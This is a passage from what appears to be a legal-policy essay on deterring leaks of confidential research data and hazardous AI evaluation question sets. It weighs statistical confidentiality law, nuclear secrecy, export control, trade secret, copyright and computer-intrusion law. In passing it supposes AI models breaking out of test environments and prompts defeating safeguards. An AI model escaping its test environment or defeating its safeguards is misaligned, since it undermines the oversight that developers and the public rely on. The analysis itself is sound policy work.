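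A custodian could measure its detection rate by having authorised testers break a rule on purpose, for example by copying a decoy file to an unapproved computer, and recording how often anyone noticed. It could also compare two independent ways of finding breaches. If an audit finds 20 breaches and researchers report 15, with three on both lists, the audit has found a fifth of the reported breaches. If it has also found a fifth of all breaches, the total is about 100, and the custodian knows of 32. This estimate would be too low if both methods tend to find the same easy cases.

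Agencies could also publish how each breach was discovered, how long that took and what happened to the person responsible. Beagle (2018), in *Breaches of IDI policy*, requested this information from Statistics New Zealand about its Integrated Data Infrastructure, a large research database, and the agency replied with a table of breaches. Similar records from American agencies, along with how many cases they referred to prosecutors and how many prosecutors declined, would show whether agencies are handling leaks quietly.

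It would be hard to tell whether penalties deter researchers from leaking data or whether few are tempted to leak it. The best evidence would come from similar researchers who used similar data under different penalties. Comparing the Census Bureau with ICPSR, the data archive that relies on contracts, would not work because census researchers cannot take the files home. Congress lengthened the maximum sentence under section 214 in 1976, but without counts of leaks before and after, nobody can tell whether the change had any effect. Anonymous surveys of researchers might help. Surveys of the people in the data are less useful because they often don't know who has seen their records. In a 1993 poll that the National Research Council cites, 3 to 15 percent of the public, depending on the organisation asked about, believed that someone had improperly disclosed their medical information, but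 it is not known how many were right.

### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have studied deterrence for decades, mostly in street crime. Their most consistent finding is that a higher chance of getting caught deters people more than a longer sentence does. Daniel Nagin drew this conclusion in a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*. He found good evidence that a higher risk of apprehension deters crime, but much weaker evidence that a higher risk of conviction or prison after arrest does.

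Studies of harsher penalties have found deterrent effects that range from very small to moderate. David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending among young offenders in Florida fell by only about 2 percent when they turned 18 and became subject to much harsher adult penalties. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that California's "three strikes" law reduced arrests among people with two serious convictions by roughly 17 to 20 percent, but it took the threat of 25 years to life for a third felony to achieve this.

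A Hawaiian probation programme called HOPE punished every detected violation quickly with a few days in jail. In a randomised trial by Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman, 21 percent of participants were arrested for new crimes within a year, compared with 47 percent of those on ordinary probation. A later trial at four sites on the American mainland found no overall reduction in arrests. The effect of quick and certain punishment may therefore depend on local conditions that are hard to copy.

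None of these studies tested researchers who use restricted data, and such researchers differ from most of the people studied. A tenured economist has more to lose from an arrest than a teenager does, and annual training reminds her of the penalty. She may also know which of her actions the computer system logs, so she could estimate her risk of detection fairly accurately.

There is some evidence that the main finding applies to professionals. In a 1991 study, John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai surveyed the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes and found a modest link between compliance and the perceived chance that regulators would detect a violation, but none between compliance and the severity of the punishment. Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson (1996) gave business students descriptions of corporate crimes and asked how likely they would be to commit them. Threats of punishment mattered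 mainly to students with weak moral objections to the act, because those with strong objections would have refused anyway.

These results suggest that the threat of punishment would work best on an insider who is tempted by money and has few scruples. It would work less well on someone like Littlejohn, who leaked because of his moral beliefs. A careless researcher does not choose to leak, though fear of punishment might make her take more precautions.

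### An expected-sanction calculation

A simple calculation shows how much a felony might add to the consequences of breaking a contract. Suppose a researcher considers leaking a file, with the following assumptions:

- The custodian detects 20 percent of leaks.
- Two percent of detected leaks lead to 60 months in prison, and the researcher dreads each month as much as the loss of three months' pay.
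- Seventy percent of detected leaks cost the researcher their post, and with it 24 months' pay.

The expected loss from prison is 0.20 × 0.02 × 60 × 3, or 0.72 months' pay. The expected loss from dismissal is 0.20 × 0.70 × 24, or 3.36 months' pay. Dismissal is a much milder punishment than prison, but on these numbers its expected loss is over four times as large because it is so much more likely.

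The threat of prison would outweigh the threat of dismissal only if more than about 9 percent of detected leaks led to prison (0.70 × 24 ÷ 180 = 0.093). The detection rate doesn't affect this comparison because it applies equally to both sanctions. If the researcher expected to serve 42 months, as Littlejohn probably will, the threshold would rise to about 13 percent.

The result depends heavily on the 70 percent chance of losing the post. Cleveland State dismissed Pesta, but NIH penalised few of the violations it reported to GAO. Many of those were minor, and an employer would probably treat a deliberate leak more severely. But if fewer than 15 percent of detected leakers lost their posts, the threat of prison would be larger than the threat of losing the post, even at a 2 percent imprisonment rate.

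The contract's main sanction doesn't affect people with no job to lose, such as a retired professor or a consultant between contracts, although a custodian could still sue them or refuse them future access. The table gives the expected sanction, in months' pay, for leakers with and without a job, assuming that the criminal statute covers both.

| | Contract alone | Contract and felony |
|---|---|---|
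| Leaker with a post to lose | 3.36 | 4.08 |
| Leaker with no post to lose | 0 | 0.72 |

A felony penalty adds to the contract's sanctions. It raises the expected sanction for the employed researcher by about 21 percent. If a buyer offered her the equivalent of 3.8 months' pay, the contract alone would not deter her, but the combination might. If the buyer offered a year's pay, neither would. For the leaker with no post, the felony penalty is the only threat, and it is small.

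Better detection would deter leaks more than a longer prison sentence would. If the custodian caught 40 percent of leaks instead of 20 percent, the employed researcher's expected sanction would double to 8.16 months' pay. Achieving the same increase through prison terms alone would require a sentence of about 33 years.

The model leaves out a good deal. A felony record can end a career even without prison, and many people fear a small chance of prison more than an expected-value calculation would suggest, while others ignore small risks altogether. The numbers are also assumptions, so the thresholds are more informative than the totals.

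### The case against criminal penalties

Phillips and colleagues oppose criminal penalties for re-identification, and much of their argument would also apply to leaks. They think supporters of such penalties assume without evidence that harsher punishment deters more. They compare this to mandatory minimum sentences, which they consider a failure, and argue that a meaningful penalty for every violation would deter more than a remote chance of a severe one.

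They also expect prosecutors to use such laws rarely. Prosecutors must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, and a well-funded defendant can make the case long and difficult. They note that criminal data protection laws are rarely used in the European Union, perhaps because a data protection authority loses control of a case once it becomes criminal. An Italian court gave three Google executives suspended six-month sentences for privacy violations, but the country's supreme court overturned them.

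A supporter of criminal penalties could accept all this and still want them as a supplement. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that a criminal law can cover people who never signed an agreement, and that a prosecutor does not have to show concrete harm, a requirement that often defeats private privacy lawsuits. They also consider loss of access, often the only contractual sanction, too weak a guarantee for the people in the data.

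They reply that criminal penalties work poorly whichever group the law covers. If it applies to everyone, offenders will be hard to find. If it applies only to institutional researchers, it will generally deter them no better than a data use agreement. The claim about institutional researchers seems too strong, because the threat of prison adds to an agreement's sanctions, especially for a researcher who has left her post. The claim that offenders will be hard to find is more persuasive for re-identification than for leaks, because someone can re-identify a record privately on a laptop, whereas a file posted online is visible. Finding out who posted it may still be difficult.

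Their most practical objection concerns the breach reports that custodians depend on. Criminal law generally protects people from having to incriminate themselves. If a researcher must report a breach that is also a crime, a court may bar prosecutors from using her report, or the whole prosecution may fail. Australia's 2016 bill raised this conflict, but the government did not analyse it in the explanatory memorandum.

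Under American law, the privilege against self-incrimination belongs to individuals, so a university cannot use it to avoid reporting a breach by one of its staff. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required drivers to stop after an accident and give their names, even though this could help a prosecutor. Courts might uphold a duty to report a data breach for similar reasons, but requiring a detailed account of what the researcher did would be harder to justify than requiring a name and address.

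Another answer is to prosecute only people who fail to report a breach, an idea that Phillips and colleagues mention but consider dubious. This would give a careless researcher a strong reason to come forward. It would also let someone who had sold a file escape prosecution by reporting the sale, so a legislature would have to limit the protection to accidental breaches.

Even if the law resolved the conflict, people might report less. A student who sees her supervisor mishandle a file may hesitate to tell the custodian if he could go to prison for it. In the calculation above, adding the felony raises the employed researcher's expected sanction from 3.36 to 4.08 months' pay. If students and colleagues kept silent often enough to reduce detection from 20 percent to below about 16.5 percent, the expected sanction would be lower than under the contract alone. Nobody has measured how much a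 felony penalty discourages reporting.

Criminal penalties could also reassure the public, but Phillips and colleagues think this reassurance is misleading if the law is rarely enforced. The reassurance may also be weak. Disclosure had been a crime for decades, yet in a 2018 survey reported by NPR, 28 percent of people were very or extremely concerned that the Census Bureau would not keep their 2020 answers confidential. The survey cannot show how many more would have worried without the penalty.

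Phillips and colleagues would rather have regulators look for violations than wait for complaints. They suggest that custodians report misuse to ethics committees, journals and the offender's institution. They also favour administrative fines like those in the European Union's data protection regulation, which can reach €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is higher. Reports to journals and employers would do little to deter a leaker outside academia. A fine could still affect him without a criminal trial, if the law covered individuals and he had money to pay.

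## Why statistical confidentiality law does not fit hazardous evaluation materials

An AI evaluator who wants a stronger deterrent than a lawsuit might think that the law covering the Census Bureau's sworn researchers already provides one. If the government also swore in the people who check hazardous test questions, the existing penalties might apply to them without new legislation.

For statistical confidentiality law to cover hazardous evaluation materials, the materials would have to reach the government in the way the statutes require, and the statutes would have to protect dangerous content as well as identities. Testing an AI model would also have to count as statistical work, and a body that tests models would need the power to swear in outsiders. The statutory text weighs against the evaluator on all four points, though more clearly on some than on others.

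### How the material reaches an agency

Section 9 of Title 13 protects information "furnished under" that title, which mostly means the answers that people and businesses give to the Census Bureau. A non-profit evaluator writes its own test questions and keeps them on its own computers, so they are not answers to anything the Bureau asked.

Working with the Census Bureau would not bring an evaluator's question bank under the protection of Title 13. Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce run joint statistical projects with non-profits that pay a fair share of the cost, so an evaluator could help the Bureau survey laboratories about their use of AI, but Title 13 would protect only the laboratories' answers.

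CIPSEA, in Title 44 of the U.S. Code, allows any federal agency to acquire information under a pledge of confidentiality, so an evaluator could give an agency a copy of its questions under such a pledge. But the criminal penalty for disclosure applies only to people who obtained the information through their position with the agency. If the evaluator had also sent the questions directly to 40 outside experts, any of them could post the questions online without committing a crime under CIPSEA.

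### Identity and dangerous content

CIPSEA's ban on disclosure protects the identity of the respondent, a term that includes any organisation that provides information to an agency. An evaluator that gave an agency its questions would therefore be a respondent, and its identity would be protected. But an agency employee who removed every trace of the evaluator from the answer keys and put them online would probably not have disclosed anything in identifiable form.

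CIPSEA also requires agencies to protect data "in accordance with such pledge", so the evaluator's lawyer could reply that the law would cover an agency's pledge to keep the questions secret, even if they did not identify the evaluator. This reading is possible, but the same section's stated purpose is to safeguard individually identifiable information, and a court would hesitate to imprison someone on the broader reading.

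CIPSEA requires an agency to conduct a comprehensive risk assessment before it releases protected data to the public, and a cautious agency could count danger to the public among the risks. But that requirement applies to the agency and does not make it a crime for an individual to leak dangerous content.

Title 13 is somewhat broader here, because it bars unsworn people from examining individual reports at all. If a company described a dangerous procedure on its census form, the law would protect it along with the rest of the form, but few companies would have any reason to include one.

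### Statistics and safety decisions

CIPSEA allows uses of data that describe groups, but a safety evaluation usually concerns one company's model. It tests whether the model would help someone make a pathogen, so that the company or the government can decide what to do. If a government agency used the result to restrict that company, it would be using the data for a nonstatistical purpose.

Some AI testing could qualify as statistical under CIPSEA. For example, an agency might estimate that a third of the models released last year could answer more than half of a set of virology questions. CIPSEA's definition of statistical activities also includes developing measurement methods, and a test set is a measurement method. But the purpose must be exclusively statistical, and it no longer would be once the agency used the same scores to judge whether a particular model was safe to release.

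CIPSEA's access rules also suit economic data better than hazardous questions and answer keys. Statistical agencies must publish applications for access and list each dataset's sensitivity in a public federal catalogue. These rules help researchers find data and check that agencies treat applicants fairly. If they applied to hazardous questions, a thief could learn from the public records which file to look for and who had asked for it.

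### Swearing in evaluators at CAISSI

The most obvious federal body to swear in evaluators is the former Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In late September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The centre's new name now appears on its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

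CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among CAISI's recent partners. CAISI could well hold hazardous materials that it wanted outside experts to check.

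Applying Title 13 to hazardous evaluation materials looks more plausible because the Census Bureau and CAISI are both part of the Commerce Department. Section 23(c) gives the Secretary of Commerce, who is responsible for both, the power to use sworn temporary staff. Suppose the Secretary has a virologist swear to observe section 9 and sends her to check answer keys at CAISI, and she posts them online two years later.

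The Secretary had no power to appoint her for this work, because section 23(c) allows temporary staff only to assist the Census Bureau in work that Title 13 authorises. Even if nobody objected to the appointment, a prosecution under section 214 would fail. Section 9 does not prohibit the disclosure of answer keys, and she did not obtain them by providing services under Title 13. She also did not break her oath, which was to keep census information secret.

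CAISSI would do little better under CIPSEA. It could collect information under a pledge of confidentiality for exclusively statistical purposes, and the criminal penalty could apply to its own sworn employees. But it could not designate outsiders as agents unless the Office of Management and Budget recognised it as a statistical agency or unit. The centre as a whole would be a poor candidate for that recognition, because its duties include writing security guidelines, looking for hidden backdoors in foreign systems and representing American interests abroad.

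A small office within CAISSI that only compiled statistics about AI might qualify. Its agents would then be limited to statistical activities, so they could not help CAISSI decide whether a particular company's model was dangerous.

It is also uncertain whether CAISSI could oversee a lifelong duty of secrecy. A House committee approved a bill in June 2026 to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has no permanent leader and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration was also planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Someone sworn to lifelong secrecy may need to ask in twenty years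 whether she can discuss an old test, and it is unclear which office would answer.

### A confidential survey of AI developers

CIPSEA would work much better for a survey. Suppose the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a statistical agency, asks AI developers how often their models broke out of a test environment in the past year and how long staff took to notice. It pledges to keep the answers confidential and use them only for statistics. An employee or sworn agent who then deliberately told a journalist about one company's incidents would risk five years in prison.

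Such a survey could be valuable because companies might admit to incidents they would never announce. It could also measure how many developers follow the key practices NIST has announced for responding to incidents during training and evaluation. The results would probably be published, since CIPSEA requires statistical agencies to publish relevant and timely statistics, but AP reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research.

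The small number of large AI developers would limit what the Bureau could publish. If 12 companies reported 40 incidents and one company accounted for 31 of them, or 78 percent, a rule like ICPSR's 60 percent limit would require the Bureau to withhold the total, which is the figure most readers would want.

The pledge would also do little to protect hazardous material in the answers. Suppose a developer describes an incident and includes the prompt that defeated its safeguards. CIPSEA would protect the Bureau's copy of the prompt as part of the developer's answer, but not the copy on the developer's own servers. If an engineer leaked the developer's copy, CIPSEA's penalty would not apply, because the engineer would not have obtained it through a position at the Bureau.

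### When the government learns of a dangerous model

The survey could also leave the government unable to act on what it learned. A developer might report that a model it plans to release next week gave testers a complete procedure for making a dangerous virus. CIPSEA would bar the Bureau from using that answer for any administrative, regulatory or law enforcement purpose that affects the developer. Congress found in the U.S. Code that confidentiality pledges assure respondents that their information will not be used against them "in any agency action".

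CIPSEA has no exception for public danger, so a statistician who sent the developer's answer to a regulator could be committing the same felony as one who sold it to a competitor. The Bureau could ask the developer to consent to the disclosure, but a developer that expected the government to block its release would have good reason to refuse. If the developer had lied instead, the Bureau could give its answer to prosecutors under a law against false statistical reports.

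The Bureau could perhaps publish a warning that did not identify the developer, for example that at least one current model gives dangerous help with viruses. But it could not name the model without identifying the developer, and the industry is so small that even a vague warning might reveal who it was.

A defender of the pledge could argue that the developer would have said nothing without it, so the government is no worse off. The pledge also covers only the information given to the Bureau, so CIPSEA would not stop a regulator from demanding the developer's own test logs if another law allowed it. But the regulator may not know to ask for them, and a statistician who knows that it should ask cannot tell the regulator.

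An agency could avoid the problem by warning developers before the survey that it might use their answers for regulation. It could not then offer CIPSEA protection, and developers would probably be less candid. The agency must decide whether to give this warning before it knows what the answers contain.

The ban on regulatory use seems justified for counting incidents across the industry, because it encourages honest answers. But it removes much of the value of government safety testing. The main reason to test a model before release is to be able to act if the test goes badly, and the ban stops the government from acting against the developer.

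### A private evaluator copies the oath

A private evaluator might copy the oath into its own contract without involving the government. The non-profit with 200 hazardous questions could require all 40 recipients to swear before a notary that they will observe section 9 of Title 13, and could print the maximum sentence of five years below the signature, as the education licence does. One recipient might then sell the answer keys.

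She has broken her contract but has not committed an offence under section 214, because she has never been on the staff of the Census Bureau or served as a local census liaison. CIPSEA does not apply because the non-profit is not a federal agency and cannot make her an agent of one. Mentioning a statute in a contract does not extend the statute to new people. The education licence can include a threat of prison because Congress had already made disclosing education data a crime.

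It would be unwise for the non-profit to rely on the threat, even though it might frighten a recipient who did not check the law. Universities usually have lawyers review data use agreements, and a lawyer who found one false threat might doubt the other terms. An honest recipient who believed the threat might hide an accidental upload instead of reporting it. The non-profit would do better to list the sanctions it can impose, such as ending access and informing the recipient's employer.

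### What evaluators can borrow

Private evaluators can still copy much of how statistical agencies deal with outsiders. The most useful practice to copy is probably the personal promise. If each of the 40 recipients signs or swears individually, as ICPSR requires of research staff, they remain bound even after changing jobs.

The promise can continue after the project ends, as it does under section 214. A lifelong duty suits a dangerous laboratory procedure better than a prompt that no longer works after a fix, so an evaluator could set different periods for different materials.

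Evaluators could also easily copy CIPSEA's rules on training and record-keeping. The law requires the Census Bureau and two other statistical agencies to train their staff and agents in their legal duties and in the procedures for access. The agencies must also record who sees confidential data and for which project. An evaluator with 200 questions could likewise record which ones each recipient opened. If 30 of them appeared online and only three people had opened all 30, the evaluator could question those three first. Since a higher chance of detection seems to deter people more than a longer prison sentence, these records might do more to prevent leaks than the oath.

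An evaluator can also state the penalty next to the signature line, so that everyone who signs sees it. But it can only list penalties that already exist, and only a legislature could make a violation punishable by prison.

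## Other laws that already cover some evaluation materials

Some existing criminal laws may already apply to a private evaluator's files. Whether they apply depends on the subject of the material, who owns it or how someone obtained it, so parts of the same test set can have very different protection. Suppose the non-profit's 200 hazardous questions include 20 about nuclear weapons, 100 about pathogens and 80 about cyberattacks. Leaking the nuclear questions could in the worst case lead to life in prison, while leaking the others might lead only to a lawsuit.

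### Nuclear weapons data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects Restricted Data, which it defines as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. The definition excludes only data the government has declassified or removed from the category, and it does not depend on who wrote the data. The government interprets the Act to mean that such information is secret from the moment someone works it out, even in a private laboratory, which lawyers call being "born secret". An AI model that produced a workable bomb design from published physics could therefore create Restricted Data on a company's own server.

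Section 2274 of Title 42 applies to anyone who holds the data "lawfully or unlawfully" (OpenJurist, *42 USC 2274*), so it covers thieves and bloggers as well as weapons scientists. A person who discloses the data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to life in prison. A person who discloses it with only reason to believe that someone will use it that way faces up to ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine (FindLaw, *42 U.S.C. § 2274*).

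A separate offence, with a much lighter penalty, covers current and former employees of the government, its contractors and its licensees who knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorised person (Counsel Stack, *Disclosure of Restricted Data*). The prosecutor need not show harmful intent, but the only penalty is a fine of up to $12,500 (uscode-io, *42 U.S.C. § 2277. Disclosure of Restricted Data*).

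A contractor's engineer might give a newspaper a model's bomb design to show that the developer ignored a danger. He risks ten years in prison if he had reason to believe that a foreign state would use the design. Otherwise this Act may expose him only to the fine, a lighter penalty than a sworn census researcher risks for revealing one firm's payroll. The newspaper's reporter would not commit an offence merely by accepting the document because, according to Counsel Stack's *Receipt of Restricted Data*, acquiring the data is a crime only with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Publishing it could still be an offence.

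The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains U.S. nuclear weapons, has worked with the AI developer Anthropic since 2024 to test whether Anthropic's Claude models give dangerous nuclear help. In August 2025 Anthropic described a classifier, a program the two had built together to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic said that NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators at a classification level its technical staff could receive, and that Anthropic wrote artificial prompts to test the program.

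This arrangement keeps the most dangerous knowledge inside the government, but it may leave the material outside with less protection. If the list contains no Restricted Data, the offences above do not cover leaking it. A civil penalty might still apply, because Counsel Stack's *Civil monetary penalties for violations of Department of Energy regulations regarding security* also covers "other classified or sensitive information" held by parties to contracts or agreements with the department. A party would owe the penalty only if it or one of its employees broke one of the department's security rules.

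Courts have not settled how far the born-secret idea applies to private writers. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had put together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the question. In any case, the Act deals only with nuclear matters, and 180 of the non-profit's 200 questions fall outside it.

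### Classified information

Classification can also cover information about pathogens and cyberattacks. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify information on subjects that include weapons of mass destruction and the weaknesses of national security systems, if its disclosure could damage national security. But the order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. Officials could therefore classify answer keys that they had commissioned, but not those the non-profit wrote for itself.

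The main criminal provision, section 793 of Title 18 in the Espionage Act, protects information relating to the national defence and does not mention classification. Courts generally limit this to information the government has kept closely held. A person who wilfully gives such information to someone not entitled to receive it can go to prison for up to ten years. For information that is not in a document, the prosecutor must also show that the person had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

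Section 793 covers two groups of people whom most secrecy laws miss. One subsection applies to people who were never authorised to have the information, which could include a downstream holder. Another makes it a crime to let a document leave its proper place through gross negligence, also with a maximum of ten years. Someone who left classified answer keys on a train might be guilty under this subsection, whereas CIPSEA would require a wilful disclosure.

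Classifying the questions would bring them under a strong criminal law but make them hard to share. Each of the non-profit's 40 experts would need a security clearance and an approved place to read them, and the institution abroad would probably have to drop out, so many of the people who were supposed to check the questions would be excluded.

### Export controls

An evaluator can break export law without intending to make anything public. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations control "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use listed items. The list includes many dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, so an evaluator may need a licence to export instructions for producing one. The rules also control technology for developing "intrusion software", with exclusions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents.

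If the non-profit shows controlled technology to a foreign virologist in Boston, the regulations treat this as an export to the country where she most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, even if no file leaves the United States. This "deemed export" rule exempts US permanent residents and certain refugees. An evaluator with 40 recipients would therefore have to ask about their nationality before sharing some of its answer keys.

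A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The government can also impose civil penalties of more than $300,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction, without proving that the violation was wilful. J. Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, was sentenced to four years in prison in 2009 under a related law on military technology, partly because he had let Chinese and Iranian graduate students see technical data from an Air Force drone project.

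However, many test questions would not count as controlled technology. A multiple-choice question about how a virus enters a cell contains much less information than instructions for growing the virus. Some answer keys and model outputs contain full protocols, which are more likely to qualify.

The law is also an odd fit for secret tests because its regulations do not apply to most published technology or to fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share and for which they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A team that plans to publish all its questions can usually discuss them with foreign colleagues. If it agrees to keep the dangerous ones secret for security reasons, it probably loses the exclusion for those questions and may need a licence to discuss them with the same colleagues.

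The exclusion for published material may also make a public leak harder to prosecute than a private one. A recipient who emails one answer key to a friend in another country may commit a serious crime. If he posts it on a public website instead, he could argue that he has published it and that the regulations no longer apply. A prosecutor could answer that the upload was itself an export of material still secret at the time, but the defence would still have a plausible argument.

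### Trade secrets

Trade secret law protects information on any subject, dangerous or not, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people do not know it. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which most states have adopted, that value may be "actual or potential" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, 2019). The federal definition is similar.

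Secret test questions can be trade secrets, even if a non-profit owns them. In the Texas case *American Registry of Radiologic Technologists v. Bennett*, federal judge Ezra (2013) held that licensing exam questions for X-ray operators were trade secrets under Texas law. The registry spent about $1,018 on each question, let only certain employees see the questions and required test-takers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The owner of a preparation course argued that anyone could find the same facts in a library. Ezra replied that this did not put the registry's precise questions in the public domain.

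The registry still did not win judgment at that stage. The course owner had emailed former students urging them to recall questions from their exams, but the emails did not say which exams, and she said she also prepared students for other exams. Ezra held that the registry would have to prove at trial that the questions had come from its own exams.

An AI test set has a comparable value. A developer that obtained the answers could train its model on them, report a better safety result and win customers. The set's value therefore comes from its secrecy. This is as true of a harmless test like VirBench as of a hazardous one, because a question's danger does not itself give it economic value. If an answer key merely copies procedures from published papers, the non-profit may own a secret in the selection of procedures but not in any one of them.

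Stealing a trade secret is a crime under section 1832 of Title 18 only if the thief intends to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intends or knows that this will injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, a requirement that a free evaluation by a non-profit might not meet. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison. Under section 1831, it rises to 15 years and a $5 million fine if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. Both sections also cover anyone who knowingly buys or receives a stolen secret.

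A recipient who sold the answer keys to an AI developer could well be guilty, but one who posted them to embarrass the non-profit, with no benefit to anyone's business, probably would not be. Federal law also gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but this immunity does not cover disclosure to a newspaper.

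### The medical board's leaked questions

Exam boards have also used copyright alongside their contracts with candidates. Copyright binds even people who never signed a contract. The American Board of Internal Medicine, a non-profit that certifies doctors, reuses its questions and makes every candidate promise not to disclose them. While searching the internet for leaks, it found sample questions on the website of Arora Board Review, a test-preparation company in New Jersey. According to Courthouse News, the board accused the company's founder, Rajender Arora, of encouraging doctors to memorise exam questions and reproduce them for him.

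The board sued Arora and settled. His emails led it to individual doctors. *American Board of Internal Medicine v. Von Muller* (Joyner, 2012) describes the case of one of them, the gastroenterologist Sarah Von Muller. In 2008 she paid Arora $480 for questions and promised to send him more after her exam. About ten months after the exam, she sent him dozens from memory. The board withdrew 77 questions from its pool. Its finance chief put the cost of replacing each question, including the investigation, at $3,926, or at least $196,300 for the 50 at issue in the trial.

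The jury awarded $91,114, made up of $82,446 for copyright infringement and $8,668 for breach of contract. It found that some of what Von Muller copied had no copyright protection, because there were only a few ways to express the medical point. Joyner thought this explained why the jury awarded less than the board had asked for. He also rejected her argument that the contract claim merely repeated the copyright claim, because the contract claim concerned a broken promise rather than copying. A custodian can therefore bring both claims.

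The board lost money on the case. According to Joyner (2014), *American Board of Internal Medicine v. Von Muller*, it spent more than $859,000 on lawyers for the copyright claim and another $1 million or more defending itself against her counterclaims. It asked for $371,049 of its costs and got $41,223, because Joyner wanted to deter such conduct without ruining her. Including the verdict, the board won about $132,000, roughly 15 percent of what it spent on the copyright claim alone. The board may have considered the deterrent effect worth the money, since this was one of five such suits against doctors in the same court.

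The board later lost a similar case altogether. In 2009 Jaime Salas Rushford emailed notes to Arora. The board claimed the notes came from a colleague who had described her exam to Salas Rushford by telephone, and it sued in 2014. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright case* reports that a lower court dismissed the suit as too late, but an appeals court revived it in 2020, holding that the three-year time limit ran from the board's discovery of the leak. That rule helps a custodian who learns of a leak years later.

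But the same appeals court ruled against the board in January 2026, in the unpublished opinion *American Board of Internal Medicine v. Jaime Salas Rushford, M.D.* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). The claim had narrowed to 46 questions, in a pool that seemed to contain thousands, and the board never produced the exam the colleague had taken, so the court could not tell whether she had seen any of the 46. The board had also registered its 2009 questions a month after the emails, too late to claim the fixed "statutory" damages that an owner can collect without proving its loss.

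Judge Shwartz, who agreed with the result, thought the colleague might well have seen some of the 46 questions, but that the notes were too different from them to infringe. The board owned its multiple-choice questions but not the medical knowledge they tested, and the notes were not in the form of questions.

Her reasoning poses a more serious problem for an AI evaluator than for a medical board, because a recipient could release the hazardous part of a dangerous procedure by explaining it in his own words, without infringing anyone's copyright. Copyright works better against exact copies. An evaluator can ask a website to take down a copied question set without first going to court, even if a stranger posted it.

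An evaluator could avoid the board's two procedural mistakes by registering its questions before sharing them and recording which questions each recipient opened. It should also check that it holds a copyright. Copyright doesn't cover work that federal employees write as part of their duties, so a question bank written by CAISSI's staff would have none. A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, which probably excludes most raw model outputs.

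Copyright also restricts some disclosures in the public interest. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled against a Chicago teacher who had printed whole school tests in his newspaper to show how bad they were. The court accepted that a critic may quote as much of a test as his criticism needs. Wilful infringement can be a crime, with up to five years in prison for a first offence. That maximum generally depends on the retail value of the copies, though, and secret questions have no retail price.

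### Computer intrusion

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in section 1030 of Title 18, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The basic offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the intruder acted for financial gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. If a court valued test questions at the medical board's replacement cost, two questions would exceed that threshold. A separate offence, which carries up to ten years, covers some intrusions that obtain defence secrets or Restricted Data.

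The Act offers little protection against recipients who misuse material they are allowed to access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. By the same reasoning, a recipient who downloads all 200 questions with her own password and sells them commits no intrusion offence. She might commit one if she opened a folder the evaluator had closed to her.

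The Act is less clear about someone who gets a password by lying about who he is. A prosecutor could argue that permission obtained by fraud does not count, but the evaluator did give him access. The Act does not apply to a blogger who finds stolen questions on a forum and reposts them, since he has not broken into a computer.

### Teaching people to make weapons

Section 842(p) of Title 18 is the American law closest to a ban on spreading dangerous knowledge. It forbids anyone to teach or distribute information about how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, if they intend someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence or know that the recipient intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

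The law covers biological and chemical weapons, so it could apply to the non-profit's pathogen protocols. The information does not have to be secret, and the offender does not have to have signed anything or worked for anyone. Prosecutors have used the provision against Jarrett Smith, an American soldier who passed on bomb-making instructions online. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced in 2020 to 30 months in prison.

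The intent requirement excludes nearly every leak by an approved expert. A scientist who sells the answer keys to a competitor for money, or gives them to a reporter to publicize a danger, does not intend to help anyone carry out an attack. Even someone who carelessly posts them, knowing that a terrorist might read them, does not intend an attack or know of a particular person who plans one. Congress had good reason to write the law narrowly, because a broader one would threaten chemistry teachers and publishers. The law also does not cover instructions for a cyberattack, unless they concern one of the listed weapons.

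### British secrets law and the AI Security Institute

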